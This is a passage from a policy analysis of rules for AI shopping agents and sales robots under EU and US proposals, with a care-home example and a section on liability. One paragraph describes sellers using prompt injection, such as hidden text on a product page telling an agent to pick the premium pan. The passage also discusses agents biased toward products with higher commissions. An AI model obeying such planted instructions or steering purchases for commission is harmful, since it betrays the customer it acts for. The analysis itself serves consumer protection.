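The approval step would stop purchases the customer did not expect. It would do less against persuasion, because the agent that recommends the pan also asks for the approval, and because a warning and a label left most of the chatbot's influence intact in the book experiment. The rule may have more effect on how companies earn money. An agent funded by commissions could not offer unprompted purchases, but one funded by user subscriptions could.

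Article 26 does not cover financial services, and Article 27 would relax some information duties when both buyer and seller use automated systems. These rules probably cover a home robot that orders a story package for its owner, but probably not a shop robot that only recommends pans, because the shop robot concludes no contract for the customer. In Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues' *Digitalregeln* (2026), a collection of expert statements, Busch welcomes the rules because neither the Digital Services Act nor the AI Act covers AI buying agents. According to the same publication, the whole act is expected to be binding by 2030 at the latest.

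In the US, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) in July 2026. The law firm DWT explains that the bill would let people appoint an AI agent to use large online platforms for them "on the same terms as a user". Platforms would have to give outside agents access as good as they give their own agents. Agent providers would register with the FTC, which could remove those that broke the rules.

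The bill's duties of loyalty are stricter than the European ones. An agent would have to follow its user's instructions, avoid self-dealing, keep auditable records, and not use the customer's data for advertising. Users could not waive these duties. The European proposal allows a paid recommendation if the customer approves it, but an American provider that took the same payment might breach its duty to avoid self-dealing. The bill is still before a Senate committee.

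Access matters because a platform that blocks outside agents leaves its customers with only the platform's own agent. Amazon obtained an order against Comet, a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity, but a federal appeals court set the order aside about three months before the Commission published its proposal. The court held, on the record before it, that the user who directed the agent was the person accessing Amazon's systems under the federal computer fraud law.

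Even with a loyal agent, some of the sales pressure would shift from the customer to the agent. DWT expects sellers to target agents, for example through prompt injection, the placing of text where an AI model will read it as an instruction. A product page could hide an instruction to choose the premium pan. Busch's paper warns that EU law protects consumers from dark patterns but gives no equivalent protection to the agents acting for them.

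A buying agent also helps only when the buyer deals with the seller through it, which is not the case when someone talks directly to a robot at a shop counter or in a living room. The people who most need protection may be the least likely to set up a buying agent.

### Comparing the safeguards

Most practical safeguards work whichever of these views prevails. The table compares seven, and its evidence column covers whether each measure would reduce the harm, not whether the harm exists.

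| Safeguard | Harm it addresses | Evidence for it | Cost | How a deployer could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause before payment | Hurried purchases | Moderate, from human sellers | Delay for customers who are sure | Taking a deposit to "reserve" the product |
| Right to cancel any sale made by a machine | Regret after the customer gets home | Weak, since few people use existing rights | Returned goods | Having a clerk close the sale |
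| No unsolicited approach | Surprise and intrusion | Moderate, from people's reactions to robots | Fewer conversations, perhaps not fewer sales | Placing the robot where everyone must pass |
| No displayed distress after a refusal | Buying out of guilt | Moderate for time spent chatting, none for purchases | Almost none | Showing the distress before the customer refuses |
| Spending limit | Large losses by a few customers | No trials with sales agents, but it caps the loss directly | Some wanted purchases blocked | Splitting the price between accounts |
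| Access to a human | Errors, and customers who can't end the conversation | Mixed | Wages | Long waits, or staff on commission |
| Kept logs of scripts and instructions | Hidden steering | Strong that instructions matter, none yet that logs deter | Storage and loss of privacy | Building the preference into the model |

The evidence for a pause before a sale comes from car dealers, who often sold GAP insurance as an extra when customers bought a car. This insurance covers the difference between what a car cost and what an insurer pays if it is written off. Since 2015, the Financial Conduct Authority has generally required British dealers to wait two days between explaining the policy and selling it, and it later found that they sold fewer policies as a result. Some of the unsold policies may have been useful to customers, and a robot selling pans is a different setting, but the rule dealt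 with the same problem of a practised seller and a customer who had not come for the extra.

In the Deakin University experiments, some customers reconsidered only when the seller asked them. A pause should therefore end with the seller asking whether the customer still wants to buy, and the sale should lapse if the customer does not answer.

Clarifying that a robot on the doorstep counts as the trader would extend the right to cancel to the customers who most resemble those the law was written for. A right to cancel every machine-made sale would treat two buyers of the same pan differently because one of them spoke to a robot. Sellers could also avoid it easily by having a human close the sale, as already happens in Aishida's shops.

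A ban on unsolicited approaches may do shops little harm, because the people in Yang, Garnier and Djelassi's experiments responded better to a robot that waited for them. National governments may be able to restrict doorstep selling by robots without waiting for new EU rules. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Digital Fairness Act would preserve the existing exception that lets member states adopt stricter rules on unsolicited doorstep visits. A country that used this exception should name machines explicitly, so that nobody can argue that a robot is not a visiting trader.

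Showing distress is the easiest behavior to forbid and one of the easiest to test for. A rule could require that, after a customer refuses, the agent acknowledge the refusal once, show no sadness in its face, voice or words, and mention no bad consequences for anyone. The last requirement is needed because "Your daughter will be disappointed" makes a customer feel guilty even if the agent doesn't appear sad.

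Human staff are not a sure safeguard. Having a salesperson nearby did not make a robot's approach feel less intrusive, and some shoppers feel more judged by a person than by a machine. Still, a customer should be able to reach someone who can cancel an order or correct a mistake, and that person should not earn more when the customer keeps the product.

A useful log records the agent's instructions, the model's version, the commissions, and every offer and refusal. A deployer could still hide a bias toward products with higher commissions by training it into the model or by feeding the model a product list ordered to favor them. Keeping the old version in working order would let an expert test whether different commissions change its advice. An EU customer whom the trader never told about the right to cancel can have more than a year to use it, so a log deleted after 90 days could be gone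 before a dispute begins. Text is enough for most purposes, and keeping it instead of video protects bystanders' privacy.

Logs and the ban on showing distress are cheap enough to require of almost every sales agent. A pause and a spending limit cost honest sellers significant money, so they fit best where the product is expensive or the customer depends on the agent.

### A care-home robot that sells subscriptions

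In this invented example, a care home in an EU country rents a companion robot for its 40 residents. The robot plays music and reminds people to drink. In the evenings, it chats with them and offers a music and photo subscription for €12 a month. The robot's maker sells the subscription and pays the home €3 a month for each subscriber. After six months, 14 residents have subscribed, and five of them have not used the service since the first week.

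The home earns 14 × €3 = €42 a month, or €504 a year. Five residents together pay 5 × €144 = €720 a year for a service they don't use. A loss of €144 each would probably not meet the AI Act's threshold of significant harm. The rule against undue influence fits better, because residents who rely on the robot for company, and may be unable to leave the room, are poorly placed to refuse.

A trial at the home would be too small to measure how much the evening chats add to sales. With 20 residents in each of two groups and about a quarter subscribing, the earlier formula gives a smallest reliably detectable difference of about 39 percentage points. The home therefore has to choose safeguards without knowing how much the chats add.

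The most important safeguard is that the robot should never raise the subscription itself, though it may answer residents who ask about it. Residents come to the evening chat for company, and an offer during it makes them choose between buying something and feeling they have disappointed the robot. If a resident says no, the robot should drop the subject without acting sad.

The home should also stop taking the commission. The maker could instead cut the price to €9, which would cost it nothing and save the 14 subscribers a total of €504 a year. The home's staff could then act as an independent check by asking residents, the day after they ask to subscribe, whether they still want to. If a resident does not remember the conversation, the sale would lapse. This would protect residents better than a written notice, which some could not read or would forget.

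A limit of €15 a month on everything bought through the robot would leave room for one subscription and cap any resident's loss at €180 a year. The resident, or whoever legally manages the resident's money, would set the limit. The maker should also end a subscription that nobody has used for two months. Someone outside the home and the company, such as a relative the residents choose, could read a monthly summary of offers, refusals and unused subscriptions that leaves out private conversations.

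Trial offers need safeguards because they turn a small commitment into continuing payments. The Digital Fairness Act would require a reminder at the end of a free trial and express confirmation before the paid contract begins. Busch, in Busch and colleagues, points out that a trial costing a symbolic €1 would escape this rule. The home's contract with the maker should require the same confirmation after any trial, whatever it costs.

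Some other measures would add little. The residents probably already have 14 days to cancel an online subscription, and a special right to cancel sales made by machines would not help a person who has forgotten buying anything. Giving the robot a plainer face or a flatter voice could make it less enjoyable company for residents, and the evidence that these features sell subscriptions is weak. If a resident could not understand the contract, national law on mental capacity may make it invalid, whatever the robot did.

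### Who answers for a breach

The resident's family might complain to the home, to the robot's maker or to the company whose language model writes what the robot says. Under EU consumer law, the trader is responsible first, and here that is the maker, because it sells the subscription. If the home takes a commission for helping to sell the subscription, it may be a trader too, because the directive includes anyone acting on a trader's behalf. In an ordinary shop, the trader is the business that deploys the robot. None of these traders can avoid responsibility by blaming the software.

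Under the AI Act, the maker must also design the robot to disclose that it is a machine. The act's ban on harmful manipulation applies both to companies that put a system on the market and to those that use it. New EU product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They would help a resident who was injured by the robot, including one who suffered medically recognised psychological harm, but they do not cover the price of an unwanted subscription.

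The supplier of the language model will rarely be directly accountable to the customer. Its main duty under the AI Act is to document the model for companies that build on it. This changes if it supplies the finished sales agent under its own name. In the US, the FTC can pursue a company that gives others the means to deceive, but in December 2025 it withdrew such an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate false customer reviews.

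Contracts determine who ultimately bears the cost. DWT advises companies to cover logging, incident reports and liability in their agreements with agent suppliers. A fair division would make each company pay for what it controls. If the home added the line about the disappointed daughter, it should bear the loss, but if the line appeared after the maker installed an update, the maker should reimburse the home. A log of versions and instructions lets them tell which happened.

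The rules are much less settled when the customer's own agent makes the mistake. DWT gives the example of a person who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. Warner's bill does not allocate that loss among the consumer, the hotel, the platform and the agent's provider, and Busch found little guidance in existing EU rules. For now, a price limit in the agent's settings protects the consumer better than a later claim for compensation.
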